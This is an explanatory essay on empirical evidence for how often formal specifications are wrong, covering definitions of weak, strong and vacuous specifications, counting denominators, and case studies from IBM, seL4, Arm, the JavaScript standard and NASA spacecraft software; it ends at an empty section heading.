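# How often formal specifications are wrong: the empirical evidence

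## What it means for a specification to be wrong, and how errors are counted

A formal specification is a precise statement, in logic or code, of what a system must do, together with the assumptions its writers make about the system's environment. Formal verification means proving that a system meets its specification, usually by writing a proof that a computer checks or by searching every state the system can reach. Engineers have applied it to processors, compilers, cryptographic libraries and operating systems, and more recently to programs that move money on blockchains. The work is slow and needs specialists, so organisations tend to reserve it for systems in which a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

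A proof covers every input to a program, whereas testing covers only some. But a proof shows only that the program matches its specification, so if the specification describes the wrong behaviour, the proof can succeed and the program will still misbehave. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, traces this observation to 1985, but it is at least nine years older. *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (Gerhart, 1976) includes a paper that Gerhart wrote with Lawrence Yelowitz on mistakes in published programs. Many of those programs were teaching examples for the rigorous methods of the day, and Gerhart and Yelowitz put specification errors in their own category.

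Measuring how often specifications are wrong requires some agreement on what "wrong" means and on what to divide the number of errors by.

### Specification, proof and trusted base

The most common kind of specification attaches two conditions to a piece of code. The precondition P(x) must hold of the input x before the code runs, and the postcondition Q(x,y) must hold between the input x and the output y afterwards. Specifications of larger systems often add invariants, which are properties that should hold in every state the system can reach. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, work with the set of outputs that a specification permits for a given input, which in simplified notation is

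A(x) = {y : Q(x,y)}.

A program meets the specification if, for every x that satisfies P, its output is in A(x). *DafnyCert* is about Dafny, a language in which programmers write both conditions next to the code and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets them.

A proof's trusted base is everything it relies on without proving: the specification, the verifier, any unverified code and the hardware. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to memory and devices), list theirs in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as modelled, and that devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The developers also assume that their logic is consistent and that their proof checker worked correctly, but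 they advise concerned readers to look at the other assumptions first. The proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape, which the developers know is false because the proof does not cover timing.

The seL4 developers report no functional defects in the kernel's 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the proof in 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code. A functional defect here means that the code departs from the specification, so the record would be the same even if the specification described something nobody wanted. The developers acknowledge that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties do not capture.

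### The sorting example

A function that sorts a list of whole numbers into ascending order should return [1,2,6,7] for the input [1,6,7,2]. A first attempt at the postcondition might require only that each element of the output be no larger than the next. The correct output satisfies this, but so do [1,42,100] and the empty list, in which nothing is out of order. A(x), the set of outputs the postcondition accepts for this input, is infinite. Goldweber and colleagues point out that many newcomers to verification write this postcondition, and that a one-line program that ignores its input and returns the empty list passes verification against it.

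A second clause can require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. This cuts A(x) down to one list, [1,2,6,7]. If the writer had instead required the output to equal the input, the output would have to be in order and also be [1,6,7,2], which is out of order. A(x) would then be empty, and no program could meet the specification.

Experts have left out the second clause too. Gerhart and Yelowitz found it missing from several published treatments of sorting, and noted that a program setting every element to zero would then count as a correct sort. Some authors proved only the ordering and left the "same elements" property to the reader, because it is awkward to prove formally but easy to see by inspection if the program only ever swaps two elements. Gerhart and Yelowitz did not object to this, provided the author says so.

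### Kinds of error

I(x) is the set of outputs that people want for the input x. A specification is too weak if A(x), the set of outputs it accepts, contains some output outside I(x), and too strong if A(x) leaves out some member of I(x). *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a task that shows both errors. The program must return the last index at which a list of numbers goes down, or −1 if it never does. A specification that permits −1 for every list is too weak, because −1 is wrong for [6,0,1,2,3], which goes down at index 1 (counting from zero). A specification that accepts only an index at which the list goes down is too strong, because it forbids −1 for lists that never go down.

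The terminology for these two faults is inconsistent. Dai and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it is not too weak and "complete" if it is not too strong. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, reverses the two terms.

A specification is infeasible if A(x) is empty for some input that the precondition allows, for example because it requires a sorted list to equal an unsorted one. It is vacuous if no input satisfies the precondition, so every program passes. In less extreme cases of vacuity, a property holds only because the situation it concerns never arises or because part of the property doesn't affect whether it holds. Verification tools can detect some of these cases automatically. A related but milder fault is a precondition that excludes inputs the program will receive in practice, so that a valid proof doesn't cover them.

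A specification that is too strong is easier to catch than one that is too weak. A postcondition that forbids what the code does makes the proof fail, so somebody has to find out why, whereas one that permits too much makes the proof easier. The errors that remain in the specifications of finished, verified systems are therefore probably mostly of the weak kind, whatever the mix was at the start. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses 182 Dafny examples with a deliberate defect in either the specification or the English requirement, and all 182 still verify. The benchmark's design required them to verify, so the result shows that such errors can pass a verifier but not how often they do.

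Errors can also occur in a specification's environment assumptions, which are what it takes for granted about networks, hardware, users or attackers. Goldweber and colleagues examined a verified version of QBFT, a protocol with which computers on a blockchain network agree on the next block even if some of them are dishonest. The formal model let a dishonest machine copy signed approvals out of only some of the messages it received, although a real attacker could copy them out of any. Once the researchers lifted this restriction, the safety proof failed. The model also erred in the opposite direction by letting a dishonest machine use honest machines' approvals that it had never received. The two faults had roughly cancelled out, and the proof had gone through. An assumption that restricts the attacker too much weakens the final guarantee, even though it looks like an extra condition.

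Sometimes the writer leaves a property out. In her doctoral thesis, Gerhart had proved the correctness of a program for generating magic squares, which are grids of numbers with the same sum along every row, column and main diagonal. The specification required equal sums but did not require the grid to contain each whole number from 1 up to the number of cells, so a grid of zeros would have passed. She and Yelowitz repeat a story about a professor who set the same incomplete problem as an assignment and received a program from a student that filled the grid with zeros. A missing property is one way a single postcondition can be too weak. In a large specification it is harder to spot, because every clause that is present may be correct. Ji and Xu, in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, call such an unintended gap a blind spot.

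### Why nobody can prove that a specification matches intent

The definitions of "too weak" and "too strong" both depend on I(x), which nobody has written down in a form that a computer could check. Such a version would be a second formal specification, and the same question would arise about it. Dai and colleagues point out that a solver can often decide whether two formulas are equivalent, but not whether a formula means what the user meant, because only the user knows that. Gerhart and Yelowitz had already written that this step "must necessarily remain informal".

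A request in ordinary language may not settle which specification is correct. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one reader will expect [1,2,3,4], which keeps one copy of the 2, and another will expect [1,3,4], which drops the 2 entirely. Either reading is easy to formalize, and a program can provably satisfy the one the user did not intend. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) concludes that users have to check the formal specification themselves, and so proposes specification languages close enough to English for a non-programmer to read. That may work for short requests, but large programs raise an older objection. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, gives the complexity of specifying real programs as one reason to doubt that formal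 verification would be easy to justify or manage.

People can compare a specification with other expressions of the same intent, such as the code, the tests, worked examples, the English requirement or a reviewer's judgement. Ji and Xu build their method on this redundancy. The specification, code and tests all derive from the same requirements, but ideally different teams write them in different styles, so the same mistake is unlikely to appear in all three. If an altered program still meets the specification but fails a test, the test checks something intended that the specification omits. Gerhart and Yelowitz recommended an easier comparison, the "absurd program test", in which one looks for the shortest program that satisfies the specification and checks whether it is silly. The seL4 developers keep running tests on code they have already proved correct, partly to confirm that the kernel's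 interface is what they intended.

Any of these standards can be wrong. Code has bugs, and *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) warns that a specification extracted from code may inherit them. Reviewers miss errors. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two arrays that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required only that every element of the result occur in both arrays and that none repeat, so an empty list always satisfied it. A second attempt at a specification may repeat the first one's mistake, which Dai and colleagues say is common when language models write both. The less independent two sources are, the less their agreement shows. Disagreement is firmer evidence, since at least one of the two must be wrong, but it doesn't show which.

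### Weak on purpose

A specification can permit several outputs for the same input without being wrong. For example, a function that looks up a word in a text might reasonably return any position where the word occurs. Ji and Xu hold that a good specification should be complete enough to capture what the stakeholders intend and abstract enough to leave the programmer some freedom. A specification that merely mirrors the code is of little use for checking that code.

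Whether a specification is determinate, meaning that it permits exactly one output for each permitted input, is a separate question from whether it is wrong. Silva and colleagues checked the specifications of 3,910 verified Dafny methods from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 of them, or 85%, permit more than one output for some input. For each of these, they produced a second program that also verifies but gives a different answer. Some of these specifications are plainly defective. For example, one function computes the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder so that a person can climb it, but its postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative. However, the 85% should not be read as an error rate, because it includes any specification that deliberately leaves a choice open.

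A determinate specification, which permits exactly one output for each input, can also be wrong. Amster and colleagues give the example of a method that should remove the first element of an array, but whose postcondition describes the array without its last element. The only output this postcondition permits is usually incorrect.

### What to divide by

Suppose a bank verifies four programs containing ten functions in total. Each function has its own specification, and the ten specifications contain forty clauses in all. An auditor reviews everything and finds twelve defects. Nine are in unverified code and tools, and three are in specifications. Two of those three are wrong clauses in one function's specification, and the third is a necessary clause missing from the specification of a function in a different program.

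| Denominator | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Properties (clauses written) | 2 of 40 | 5% |
| Specifications | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Systems | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Defects found | 3 of 12 | 25% |

All four rates are correct. The first omits the missing clause, because it was never among the forty. The rate per system tends to rise with the size of the systems, because a larger program has more chances to contain at least one error. The rate per defect depends heavily on how many defects lie outside the specifications. If the bank fixed its unverified code and tools before the audit, that rate would rise from 25% to 100% with no change in the specifications.

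Published results differ in the same way. Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification errors in six verified systems, with at least one in each, so 100% of the systems were affected. They also recount an earlier audit by Fonseca and colleagues, who found sixteen bugs in three verified systems, two of them in specifications. Specification errors were therefore one in eight of the bugs found, but we can infer little from that about what share of the specifications was sound.

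Experiments with mutants add more possible denominators. A surviving mutant is a deliberately altered program or specification for which the proof still succeeds. Ji and Xu identified 404 places to alter in the payment contracts of Diem, a digital currency project. Sixteen alterations survived verification, and 13 of those revealed real omissions. One can report this as 13 of 16 survivors (81%) or as 13 omissions over 404 places (3%), but neither figure is the share of Diem's specifications that were wrong. Survivors also need human judgement. Goldweber and colleagues, who altered specifications instead of code, decided that 13 of their 61 survivors pointed to weaknesses that the authors had intended. The researchers had planted errors in some of the specifications in that experiment.

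The choice of sample can distort an error rate as much as the choice of denominator. In s2n, Amazon's implementation of the TLS encryption protocol, Ji and Xu had 6,772 places to alter and obtained 348 survivors. They examined 22 of these by hand, prioritizing those that had also failed a test, and confirmed 21 as gaps in the specification. This 95% rate can't be assumed to hold for the other 326, because the sample favored survivors that already looked suspicious. If all 326 were harmless, the rate among survivors would be 6%.

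Error counts can also be too low because nobody has looked. A specification with no known errors may be a good one, or it may never have been read critically. Gerhart and Yelowitz state that they "did not search for these errors" but came across them in ordinary reading, mostly in work that had been reviewed. Their collection therefore has no denominator for calculating an error rate, and it presumably understates how many such errors were in print.

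Much of the evidence, both early and late, comes from examples that people wrote to illustrate a method. The magic-square specification stayed incomplete because its author regarded the example as finished once it had served its purpose in the thesis. A company that maintains a specification for years has more reason to repair it, but it also has a far larger system to describe and so more to leave out. Error rates from research prototypes could therefore be higher or lower than those for products.

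## Records kept during hardware and software verification projects

Teams that verify a product often correct its specification many times before they can complete the proof, and a few have published figures on those corrections. Others have reported errors in a reference specification, the official description of a processor or programming language that a whole industry builds on.

### Trivial passes in IBM's hardware designs

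In the 1990s, Beer and colleagues at IBM checked hardware designs with a model checker, a tool that searches every state a design can reach and either confirms a property or produces a run that violates it. They reported in 1997 that typically 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, for example because the situation they concern never arose. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* quotes this figure and the claim that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, its specification or its environment.

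The standard example is the property that every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgement. In temporal logic it reads

G(¬req ∨ F ack).

G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment", so the formula requires that whenever there is a request, an acknowledgement comes at that moment or later. Once the model checker has confirmed the formula, engineers can check whether it passed vacuously by testing whether the design also satisfies a stricter formula.

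They take one part of the formula at a time and count the negation signs that apply to it. If the number is even (positive polarity), they replace the part with "false", and if it is odd (negative polarity), they replace it with "true". Either replacement makes the formula harder to satisfy. They then run the model checker on the altered formula. If the design still satisfies it, the part they replaced did not affect the result, and the original pass was vacuous.

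In the example, no negation applies to ack, so "false" takes its place. The right-hand half of the formula can then never hold, so the formula reduces to G ¬req, which means that requests never occur. If a design satisfies this, engineers learn nothing from it about acknowledgements. One negation applies to req, so "true" takes its place and the formula becomes G F ack. This requires acknowledgements to keep occurring forever, even without requests, and a design whose acknowledgement signal is stuck on would satisfy it. One replacement for each part is enough, because any other replacement gives a formula that is no harder to satisfy. Ball and Kupferman note that for this kind of logic, detecting vacuity is in theory no harder than model checking itself.

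If the model checker rejects the stricter formula, G ¬req, it produces a run in which a request occurs. Because the original formula holds on every run, an acknowledgement follows. Beer and colleagues called such a run an interesting witness. An engineer can read it to check whether the design behaves as expected. In 2001 they reported that reading these witnesses exposed a problem in about 10% of the properties that had passed non-vacuously.

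Suppose that engineers check 100 properties of a new design and all 100 pass. By IBM's figures, 20 of the passes are vacuous, and the witnesses for the other 80 reveal a problem in 8 more, so 28 of the 100 passes hide a problem. This share depends on the assumption that every property passed. If 40 properties had failed, and the 20% referred to all 100, then 20 of the 60 passes would be vacuous and 4 of the remaining 40 would hide a problem, for a total of 24 out of 60, or 40%.

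Neither result is an error rate for specifications. A vacuous pass can come from a misnamed signal in the property, but also from a wire that the designer forgot to connect or a model of the surrounding hardware that never sends a request. The published figures do not separate these cases. One such faulty model could also make every property about requests pass vacuously, so the number of affected properties may be well above the number of mistakes. The figures summarize IBM's experience, and there is no published dataset showing how many designs and properties they cover.

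Vacuity checks, which some smart contract tools now run, also examine only the properties that somebody wrote. Ball and Kupferman observe that the designer often writes the specification, so a behaviour missing from it has probably escaped the designer's attention as well.

### Corrections to the seL4 specifications

The developers of the seL4 kernel counted their changes. Their proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each operation does, an executable specification that adds most of the design detail, and the C code. They generated the executable specification from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. They first proved that the executable specification conforms to the abstract one, and then that the C code conforms to the executable one.

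Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report that the first of these proofs led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half corrected bugs in the algorithms or design, and the developers made the rest to make the proof easier. The proof about the C code led to further changes in both specifications and the code.

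| Proof | Changes to | Corrections | For convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract to executable specification | Both specifications | about 250 | about 250 |
| Executable specification to C | C code | 160 | 54 |
| Executable specification to C | Both specifications | 34 | 44 |

Of the 160 defects in the C code, 16 were found before verification had started in earnest, when students used the kernel in projects and developers ported it to another type of processor. The 34 corrections in the last row added implementation restrictions, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers, that the specifications should have made visible to users. Without these restrictions, the specifications were too strong because they ruled out limits that the developers were willing to accept.

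These counts include more errors in the specifications than in the code, but errors in the executable specification are partly programming errors, because it is also a design. Klein and colleagues describe the bugs from the first proof as mismatches between the Haskell design and the abstract specification, and say that the developers fixed them in the Haskell. They do not split the 250 corrections between the two specifications. The executable specification had only about 200 changes in all, so between about 50 and 250 of the corrections were to the abstract one.

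The two proofs uncovered different kinds of errors. The algorithmic bugs from the first were mainly missing checks on user input, side effects that broke an invariant in the middle of an operation, and overly strong assumptions about what is true while the kernel runs. The executable specification also had surprisingly many simple typos, even though it had been tested a fair amount. In the C code, the developers mostly found typos, misreadings of the specification, and code that had not been updated after the specification changed. None of the C bugs came from a flaw in the underlying algorithm. Klein and colleagues attribute this to the precise, already verified specification that the programmers were following.

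Klein and colleagues recommend guarding against a specification that does not meet users' requirements by proving further properties of it that express those requirements. They did this for security. Proving that secrets do not leak uncovered many channels through which information could flow, some of which surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. Klein and colleagues do not count the channels as defects in the code. They changed the scheduler to close one and dealt with others by stating how users must configure the system.

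This proof also required a large change to the abstract specification, which had left some choices to the programmer. This is harmless for most purposes, but a specification that lets the kernel return either of two results also lets it choose between them based on secret information. The developers had to make the specification deterministic and repair the existing proofs, which took about 18.5 person-months. The original specification correctly described what the kernel does but was too weak to guarantee secrecy, which didn't need to be addressed until they tried to prove that guarantee.

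Assumptions about the environment can be wrong in ways that a proof does not detect. In seL4's formal hardware model, an interrupt that the kernel has disabled never arrives, so code to handle one is unreachable and should be removed. The seL4 team, however, frequently saw such interrupts on one development board. Klein and colleagues say a small change to the model could cover them.

### Arm's processor specification

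IBM's engineers and the seL4 developers were checking specifications for their own use, whereas Arm, which designs processors, publishes specifications that compiler writers, operating-system developers and chip designers depend on. Arm's specifications run to over 6,000 pages and include more than 50,000 lines of what Arm called pseudocode, written for people to read rather than for machines to run.

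*Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project at Arm to make the architecture specifications executable. v8-A is for processors that run full operating systems, and v8-M is for microcontrollers. Cleaning up syntax and type errors changed about 12% of the lines. That figure is a poor measure of correctness, because Arm had reviewed the documents extensively and few of the errors would have confused a human reader. Filling gaps was harder. In some places the pseudocode contained only a comment describing what should happen, and these simple comments often needed surprisingly complicated code.

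The project then compared the specification with as many other descriptions of the intended behaviour as possible, including Arm's own test suites. The suite for the 64-bit part of v8-A has over 11,000 programs, and the one for microcontrollers has over 3,500. One failing test exposed a conflict between the English text and the pseudocode. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, but Arm's reference simulator followed the English, and somebody had resolved the mismatch by changing the test to match the simulator. The architects told Reid's team that the pseudocode was right, and Arm corrected the English, the test and the simulator.

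Random sequences of instructions also revealed an error in the description of an instruction that queries access permissions. Reid's team then traced how data flows through the new security features of v8-M, to check that secret data could not reach code without permission to see it. This exposed places where the specification failed to express what the architects intended. It also exposed possible attacks that the architects had not considered, where the specification matched their intent but the intent was flawed. Comparing the instruction descriptions with processor designs revealed no errors in the published text, although the team found that it had misunderstood one rule. Reid does not give the total number of errors found in the project.

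All of these comparisons, apart from the data-flow analysis, have a weakness that engineers call common-mode failure: a processor or test suite derived from the specification may repeat its mistake. Reid (2017), in *Who guards the guards?*, therefore checked the v8-M specification against general properties that it ought to have. He took these from the English rules in the manual and from conversations with the architects. An example is that a processor can be halted or locked up, but never both at once. (Lockup is the state a processor enters when a fault occurs that it has no way to report.)

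For *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*, Reid (2017) wrote 38 invariants and 23 other properties, and converted the 15,000-line specification into a single formula of about 500,000 lines for an automatic solver. The solver has to show that every invariant holds after the processor resets, and that if all the invariants hold before a step, every invariant and property holds after it. When it cannot, it may produce a counterexample, which is a processor state from which one step violates an invariant or property. As a trial, the architects told Reid the symptom of a bug they had recently discovered but not its cause. His property exposed the bug, and held once he had applied their fix.

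Reid (2017) found twelve bugs in the formal part of the specification and nine issues in the English part. Two of the twelve were security bugs, and Arm fixed all twelve. The bug he calls the most serious appeared when the security extensions were switched off. The processor should then treat every memory access as non-secure, but in one case the specification treated an access as secure. Elsewhere, the specification ran a safety check after the action it should have guarded, and passed a variable in which "true" meant secure to a function in which "true" meant non-secure.

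A property could fail even when the specification was correct. One English rule gives the value of the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, after lockup. The solver found a state in which the value was four higher. The rule gave the value that a debugger sees, which for historical reasons is four lower, but didn't say so. Another clause of the same rule had been true of the previous version of the architecture, and nobody had updated it. Reid often wrote several formal versions of a rule, checked which ones held, and asked the architects whether the version that held was the one they meant. Some of the properties he had written himself were also wrong.

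Twelve bugs in 15,000 lines is fewer than one per thousand lines, but this is a minimum. With the security extensions on, the solver could prove only 33 of the 38 invariants and 19 of the 23 properties. The solver ran out of time on some of the rest, and Reid had not yet worked out why others failed. He also writes that he was "nowhere near" having written every property he thought should hold.

### The JavaScript standard

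The official JavaScript standard, ECMAScript, describes the language in numbered steps of English. Several organisations build JavaScript engines, the programs that run JavaScript code. Both the engines and the standard keep changing, so neither can simply be used to judge whether the other is correct. Similarly, according to slides from Arm (2017), specifications for real products must include the quirks of recent versions of the major implementations to be useful.

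Park, An and colleagues (2021), in *JEST*, tested the 2020 edition of the standard and four engines against each other. They used a tool to extract machine-readable rules from the standard's English text, then generated 1,700 short JavaScript programs from those rules that together exercised about 88% of the steps in the standard's algorithms. They ran each program on the extracted rules, added checks that would fail on any engine that behaved differently, and then ran the programs on the four engines. They took a test that failed on only a few engines as a sign of a bug in those engines. If most engines failed, they suspected the standard and used the pattern of passes and failures to locate the faulty step.

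One of the errors concerns comparing a number with an object, as in 42 == obj. The standard requires the engine to convert the object into a simple value first, and this conversion can throw an error. By convention, the standard puts a question mark before any call that might throw an error, to show that the algorithm has to check for it. Two steps of the comparison lacked the question mark. An engine that followed them literally would ignore the error and return "false", while real engines throw the error. Most human readers would probably supply the check without noticing it was missing.

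Park and colleagues report 27 bugs in the standard and 44 across four engines, so the standard had more bugs than the average engine, which had 11. The method may partly explain this difference. The tests covered whatever the standard specified, including obscure cases that the engines' developers had good reason to interpret sensibly. The majority rule can also wrongly attribute a bug to the standard if three engines share a misreading. If the engines implement a rule that the standard's committee never intended, every test passes and the error goes undetected.

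The standard already had an official test suite, Test262, which covers slightly more of its steps than the generated programs do. But people use Test262 to check engines, and an engine can pass by doing what the test's author expected, even where that differs from the text. Park and colleagues derived the expected results from the text itself, so an omission in the text made a test fail.

### What project records miss

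A record kept during a project includes errors that later readers can't find because the team has already fixed them. For example, the finished seL4 specifications no longer contain the roughly 250 mistakes that the first proof exposed. The team can also record the cause of an error while they still remember it. Such records are better evidence of how often a first draft is wrong than an inspection of the final version.

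The errors a team can record depend on what it compares. In 2016 the v8-M specification passed every test that Reid ran from Arm's suite, which left out debugging features and systems with several processors. The test log therefore showed no remaining errors, but a year later checking the general properties exposed twelve. Some, but not all, were in debugging features or in a configuration that Arm had tested relatively little. Errors were especially likely where one fault triggers another, which Reid attributes to the difficulty of thinking about all of the corner cases.

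How a team classifies its changes also affects the totals. Klein and colleagues list about 300 changes to the seL4 specifications as made for convenience. Many of these probably only rearranged a definition. But a developer can also make progress on a stuck proof by weakening the specification, and a count of convenience changes does not show how often this happened or whether anyone considered it a problem.

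Beer and colleagues, Reid, and Park and colleagues each reported on a checking method they had developed, and a project in which the method found nothing would have made a less interesting paper. This selection may make their results more dramatic than those of a typical project, even though each count understates the number of errors in the specification it describes.

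## Requirements and specification errors in aircraft and spacecraft software

Engineers write most requirements for aircraft and spacecraft software in English, as sentences containing the word "shall". Some researchers have traced defects in such software to their causes, including faulty requirements. Others have translated the English requirements into logic and counted the errors this revealed. The tracing studies are less direct evidence about formal specifications, but they cover software that NASA flew.

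### Defects traced back to requirements

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined 387 errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 209 (87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo) were safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake had led to it, and what flaw in the development process had made that mistake more likely.

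About half of the safety-related errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were behavioural faults, in which the software performed a required function incorrectly. The others were wrong values in a condition or limit, incorrect interactions with other parts of the system, and omitted operations, such as a missing check that incoming data are reasonable. Lutz classed 73% of the wrong-value errors as safety-related, compared with 54% of all the errors.

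Faulty interactions came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other teams, often between programmers and systems engineers. In the remaining categories, the main cause was that developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. This includes developers who misread a correct requirement and those who never received one because nobody wrote it down. The document is at fault only in the second case. Lutz found that missing requirements were involved in nearly half of the safety-related errors of this type, so a single figure for "errors due to requirements" would overstate how often the document was wrong.

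Imprecise specifications were more than twice as likely to be associated with safety-related faults as with other faults. The other faults more often came from the design phase. Lutz recommended writing formal specifications alongside the English ones.

Her percentages are shares of the errors that lasted until system testing. They exclude requirements that somebody corrected earlier and errors that nobody noticed. They also cannot be converted into a rate per requirement.

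Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, studied the 199 critical anomaly reports filed during the operation of seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has operators file a report whenever a system behaves differently from what they expected, whether or not anything is defective. Lutz and Mikulski each classified every report separately, then settled their disagreements together.

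The most common remedy was a change to documentation or operating procedures (61 reports, or 31%), followed by changes to ground software (45) and flight software (44). In roughly a third of the flight software changes, the team added a requirement to handle a rare but serious event or to compensate for hardware failures or limitations. The rest were split evenly between changes to the design and changes to the code.

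A third of 44 is about 15, or 7% of all the reports. This is not the share due to requirements, because Lutz and Mikulski do not break down the changes to ground software in the same way, and because a new procedure can also make up for a missing requirement. In one case, operators first changed a procedure to avoid the situation that had caused trouble, and the permanent fix was new software to detect and handle it.

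A new requirement also does not prove that the old ones were wrong when engineers wrote them. If an instrument wears out during a mission, an assumption about the environment that was true at launch becomes false. In eight other reports, the software behaved correctly but the operator had expected something else.

The stage at which researchers collect defects seems to affect which kind dominates. Lutz and Mikulski cite a study by Lauesen and Vinter of 200 defect reports from the months after a product's release, in which missing requirements were the most frequent cause. They also cite a study by Leszak and colleagues of defects from before operation, in which implementation defects took up 75% of the effort. Testing probably removes coding mistakes more effectively than requirement errors, because testers often derive their tests from the same requirements. In a 2023 review of 55 aerospace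 software failures, NASA attributed 40% to absent code, a category that includes missing requirements.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander during its descent to Mars in December 1999. JPL's review board concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000) that the software had most probably shut down the descent engines too early. The board could not confirm this because the lander sent no data during its descent.

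Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect touchdown. Tests had shown that the sensors could give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres above the ground. The system requirements prohibited use of the sensor data until the lander had descended to 12 metres, a height that the engineers later changed to 40. They intended the restriction to guard against failed sensors and brief false signals, but the requirement mentioned neither, and the programmers built in no protection against a brief false signal. The software read the sensors earlier in the descent and stored the results. At 40 metres it would have started acting on the data and cut the engines because of the stored false signal.

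A rule against using the data above 40 metres can be formalised in at least two ways. It could mean that the software must not shut down the engines above that height, or that it must not shut them down because of a signal that arrived above that height. The software, as the board reconstructed it, satisfies the first, weaker reading but violates the second, so a proof against the first would have succeeded.

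*The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a summary of work by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, reports that in almost all software-related aerospace accidents, the software behaved as designed, but the design was unsafe for the system as a whole. The evidence for such generalizations is limited. Leveson notes that several accident reports implicated the software without investigating how its developers had built it.

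### Why requirement errors are only indirect evidence

Even a well-measured error rate for English requirements would not be an error rate for formal specifications, because a person who turns a vague sentence into a formula has to choose a meaning and may discover the problem in doing so. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes an example from Rockwell Collins, a maker of aircraft electronics. While writing a formal description of the AAMP5 processor's instructions, a team asked the processor's developers about ambiguities in the informal documents. Those questions alone exposed two errors in the microcode, the low-level program that carries out the processor's instructions.

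Formalization helps much less when a requirement was never written down, because someone translating the English requirements has nothing to translate. Lutz's result on missing requirements therefore probably applies to formal specifications better than her results on imprecise requirements.

*Proving the Shalls* (Miller, 2004), a set of slides from a talk, rates incompleteness as "likely" in natural language, "possible" in a list of formal properties, and "eliminated" in an executable model of the requirements. The last rating is true only in the sense that such a model produces some output for every input, which may not be the output anybody wants.

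Translating English requirements into formulas can also introduce errors, and engineers who would notice a mistake in an English sentence may miss it in a formula.

### One requirement from English to formula

*Proving the Shalls*, a paper by Miller, Tribble and colleagues with the same title as the talk, describes a case study in which Rockwell Collins, the University of Minnesota and NASA examined the mode logic of a flight guidance system. Such a system compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired ones and issues pitch and roll commands. The mode logic determines which guidance modes are active. The system has a left and a right side, and in most modes one side is active while the other copies it as a backup. The example was not a product, but the engineers made it representative of one in size and complexity.

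One of the requirements concerns the flight director cues, which show the guidance commands on the pilot's display. If a side's cues are off, they shall be displayed "when the AP is engaged", where AP stands for the autopilot. With D for "the cues are displayed" and E for "the autopilot is engaged", the team's formula is

AG((¬D ∧ ¬E) → AX(E → D)).

AG means "in every reachable state", and AX means "in every possible next state". If the cues are off and the autopilot is disengaged, and the autopilot is engaged in the next state, the cues must be on in that state too.

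The condition ¬E does not appear in the English. With it, "is engaged" refers to an event, the moment at which the autopilot engages. Another engineer could take the same words to describe a continuing state and write

AG(E → D),

which requires the cues to be on for as long as the autopilot is. The two formulas differ if the autopilot is already engaged and the cues go off. The team's formula allows the cues to stay off, because its condition ¬E is false, while the alternative forbids this. If the customer wanted the cues on throughout, the team's formula is too weak on its own. If pilots should be free to switch the cues off with the autopilot running, the alternative is too strong. Both formulas also require the cues to appear in the same step as the autopilot engages, although the English sets no deadline.

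NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) requires writers to settle some of these points. They write each requirement in a restricted form of English, with separate fields for elements such as the condition, timing and response, and FRET generates a temporal-logic formula from it. *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou et al., 2020) used FRET to formalize the English requirements for ten control-system problems from Lockheed Martin. Experts assembled the problems to challenge verification tools, so they are not a representative sample for estimating an error rate.

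A requirement can also be clear but false of the system. In the flight guidance study, pressing the heading switch was supposed to select a mode called Heading Select whenever that mode was not already selected. With P for "the pilot presses the switch" and H for "Heading Select is selected", a formula of the same type is

AG(¬H → AX(P → H)).

The model checker found two ways to violate the requirement. Another event could arrive at the same moment and take precedence, and a side that was not active ignored the switch. The team added both exceptions to the English. With A for "this side is active" and Q for "a higher-priority event arrives at the same time", the formula becomes

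AG(¬H → AX((P ∧ A ∧ ¬Q) → H)).

The engineers already understood that only the active side responds to the switch, and Miller and colleagues think that stating this explicitly probably added little value. A requirement can therefore count as "incorrect" in this study even if no engineer on the project would have misapplied it. The missing question marks in the JavaScript standard are a similar case.

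The exception for simultaneous events mattered more because it belonged to a class of errors. A pilot might press a switch just as the system locked on to a navigation signal, and some such combinations put the model into an unsafe state. The model had 21 relevant inputs, all of which could change in the same step.

Some specification languages assume that only one input changes at a time. That assumption would have removed these counterexamples, but the programmers would have had to write extra logic outside the specification to enforce it. The team instead ranked the events inside the specification, with up to eleven levels of priority, and had the system act on the highest-priority event.

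### Error counts from Rockwell Collins

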